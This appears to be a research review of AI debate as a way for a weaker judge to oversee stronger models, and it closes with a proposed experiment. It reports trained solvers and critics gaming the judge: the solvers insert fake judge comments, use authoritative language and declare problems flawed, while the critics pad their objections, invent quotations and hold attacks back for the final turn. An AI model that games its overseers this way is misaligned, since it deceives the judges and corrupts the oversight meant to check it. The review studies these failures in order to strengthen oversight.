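A judge who is right most of the time may become less reliable once training starts to reward answers that exploit its weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues tested this in a mathematics experiment published in August 2026, in which the weaker AI judge stayed the same while the solver and critic improved. For comparison, they also trained a solver without a critic, which only had to convince the same judge.

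Without a critic, the solver learned to win more and more of the judge's approval even as its accuracy fell. It used authoritative language, declared problems flawed, and inserted fake comments from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these fake comments.

With a critic, the judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without a critic. Training with the correct answers instead of a judge reached 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half of the gap. Avoiding a collapse in accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because on questions with no answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

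### Padding and word limits

Debate needed word limits to get these results. Without them, the critic won almost every time by writing longer objections. AI judges often prefer longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing, and the critic had learned to take advantage of this. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

They therefore limited objections and replies to 50, 100 or 150 words, and took reward away from debaters who went over. This stopped the critic from dominating, but it also makes it harder for honest debaters, since a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain. The limits didn't apply to the solver's original solution, so a false answer could be as long and elaborate as the solver liked. The limits also can't stop debaters from making up details, as 100 words leave room for several.

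When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words, the critic did start making up quotations from the solution and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the question, often in bold or capital letters. The judge had the solution and could have checked these claims without difficulty, but it was still easily swayed.

When the solver could reply, the judge went back to looking at the mathematics, and accuracy came close to what it had been with the stronger judge. Although the solver also resorted to capitals and accusations, this is some of the best evidence that an opponent can limit the damage from invented details, provided that the judge can see for itself who is right.

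*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports more worrying results from a similar experiment. The solver also became more accurate during training, but the judge got worse, increasingly rejecting correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotive language. In a version where each side had two turns, the critic would first agree that the solution seemed correct, then attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer answer.

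The solver probably kept improving because a correct solution was still more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, even though the judge rejected too many. Wells and colleagues plotted a single training run for each method, so chance could have influenced the results. Kenton and colleagues point out that the other team's model had almost mastered its easier problems at the start, and that the team then restricted the model's private reasoning. The two experiments also differed in their models, judges and rules, so it isn't clear why one judge remained reliable and the other didn't.

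One of the critic's stock objections was that a solution was "incomplete" or "not sufficient as a proof". This objection is easy to make against any answer that leaves something open, and an honest debater who admits a gap has already partly conceded it.

Longer debates may help. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, imitated training by generating many arguments and keeping the ones that did best with the judge. When this led debaters to exploit the judge, adding rounds of debate reduced the exploitation. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from extra rounds, but their debaters weren't under pressure to find the judge's weaknesses. A second reply may help only once the other side has learned to mislead.

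None of this training gave the solver much reason to be uncertain. In their experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the solver that every question was solvable and asked it for a final answer. They also tried letting debates end in a draw, but in early tests this did no better than training without a critic. Uncertain answers will matter more on questions that the available evidence can't settle.

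### Conjunction errors in AI models

An AI judge could also overrate a detailed story by making conjunction errors of its own. The Linda problem was certainly in the models' training data, so a correct answer to it is weak evidence that a model avoids these errors. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested for them in Jev, a model that makes quick choices for other software and returns probabilities instead of text.

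Jev was asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and belong to an activist group. It answered correctly all 500 times with the original wording but incorrectly all 500 times with an edited version, where its average confidence was about 95%. Reversing the order of the two options didn't change either result.

To test Jev on more than one question, the researchers wrote 30 more conjunction problems and asked each of them 500 times. Jev gave the wrong answer in 54% of the 15,000 responses. It was always right on eleven of the problems and always wrong on nine. This time, the order of the options affected its accuracy. Jev was right 52% of the time when the conjunction came second and 40% when it came first, and on two of the problems reversing the order changed its accuracy from 0% to 100%.

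A person who answered like this would seem to have memorised the Linda problem without learning the conjunction rule. Imperatrice and colleagues don't conclude this about Jev, because they can't see its training data. Jev is also built for speed, and models that reason at length before answering may do much better.

Other researchers have found that models solve famous problems more easily than disguised versions of them. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) slightly changed well-known puzzles to make them trivial, and models often failed the new versions because they repeated the reasoning for the originals. Malek and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Jiang and others, which found that changing superficial details such as names affected how well models did on conjunction problems.

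Some newer models still fall for tempting wrong answers. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy was 96% on 50 textbook probability exercises but 59% on 20 problems with a tempting wrong answer. The best model, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, got 84% on those 20 problems. Accuracy also fell by more than 20% when the researchers disguised famous paradoxes.

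One of their problems is a variation on the Monty Hall game. Behind three doors are a car, an ordinary sheep and a sheep that a billionaire will pay a fortune to get back. You want the valuable sheep, which the host can't tell from the other one. You pick a door, and the host opens another door that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both do. You see the ordinary sheep. In the classic game you should switch, but here you should stay. If you had picked the valuable sheep, the host was certain to show you the ordinary one, but if you had picked the car, there was only an even chance of that. You are therefore twice as likely to have picked the valuable sheep as the car. Several models recommended switching.

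Another of their tests comes closer to persuasion. Avena and colleagues added a wrong suggestion to each problem and measured how much accuracy fell relative to its original level:

| What the suggestion contained | Relative fall in accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| A wrong answer alone | 11% |
| The wrong answer with faulty reasoning that the researchers had made up | 7% |
| A wrong answer with the reasoning of a model that had really made the mistake | 34% |

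Wrong answers misled the models when they came with an explanation that a capable model had found persuasive. Adding just any explanation didn't make a wrong answer more convincing. Even step-by-step reasoning gave no clear protection against the persuasive explanations. A dishonest debater would have good reason to look for these, though nobody in this test argued for the right answer.

AI judges don't necessarily share human biases. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) gave models detailed information about real people and asked them to answer as those people would. The models reproduced only between 5 and 11 of the 16 bias effects that appeared in the human answers. For example, an irrelevant number in the question influenced people's estimates of how many African countries there are, but several of the models mostly gave the correct figure. So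 a story that misleads a human judge might not mislead an AI judge, or vice versa.

### Setting an invented story against an honest doubt

None of these studies tests the central case, in which a false account with invented, coherent details competes with a true answer stated with uncertainty. Liu and colleagues let debaters embellish but not invent. Kenton and colleagues saw plenty of invention, but on problems with definite answers. In the debates about science and COVID-19, the side arguing for the truth could rely on established facts. Experiments on hedging have mostly presented an answer without an opponent who could exploit the doubt.

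A direct test would need questions whose answers the researchers know but the debaters can't fully establish. They could take case files from closed investigations, for instance, and remove the document that settled the matter. The honest debater would then have real grounds for thinking one answer more likely, and real grounds for doubt. The dishonest debater would see the same file but could make things up. Judges would read one of four kinds of debate:

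| | True answer stated without doubt | True answer with an honest hedge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **False answer with no details** | A | B |
| **False answer with five invented details** | C | D |

Comparing A with C measures how much the details help the false side against a confident opponent, and comparing B with D measures the same thing against a hedged one. If the argument about dishonest debaters is right, the details should help more against the hedged opponent. Suppose they raise the false side's share of verdicts from 40% to 45% against a confident opponent but from 45% to 65% against a hedged one. Most of the danger would then come from combining added details with a hedged opponent, and teaching honest debaters to express doubt better could remove much of it.

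Further precautions would make the result harder to misread. All the answers should be about the same length, or judges might just favor the longer ones. The honest side must be able to reply to the invented details, which the unaltered side in the detective debates couldn't do. Some of those details should be checkable in the file and others not, because a good opponent may be able to refute only the checkable ones.

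Some debates should also pair a true detailed account with a false hedged one. If hedged answers were always right, judges could learn to back whoever sounded less sure. With both kinds of debate, the researchers could work out how much weight the details and hedges deserved and compare it with the weight judges gave them. Judges should give a probability for the bare conclusion as well as picking a winner, because someone may find the bookkeeper's accuser more impressive and still think it unlikely that the bookkeeper took the money.

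Such a study would have to be large. If invented details added 8.6 points, as the changes in the detective debates did, detecting that gain against one kind of opponent would take roughly 500 verdicts in each of two groups. Detecting that the gain is 8.6 points larger against a hedged opponent would take about 1,000 verdicts in each of four groups. Rahman and colleagues collected nearly nine debate verdicts from each participant on average, so around 500 people might be enough, or somewhat more because one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other. AI judges could provide the same number of verdicts cheaply, but their answers would need checking against human ones.

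Researchers could then use the same case files to train debaters, letting them choose their own answers and whether to hedge. They would count invented details and honest admissions of doubt throughout training. If judges reward invention, invented details should increase and honest admissions of doubt should decrease, even among debaters that were honest at the start.
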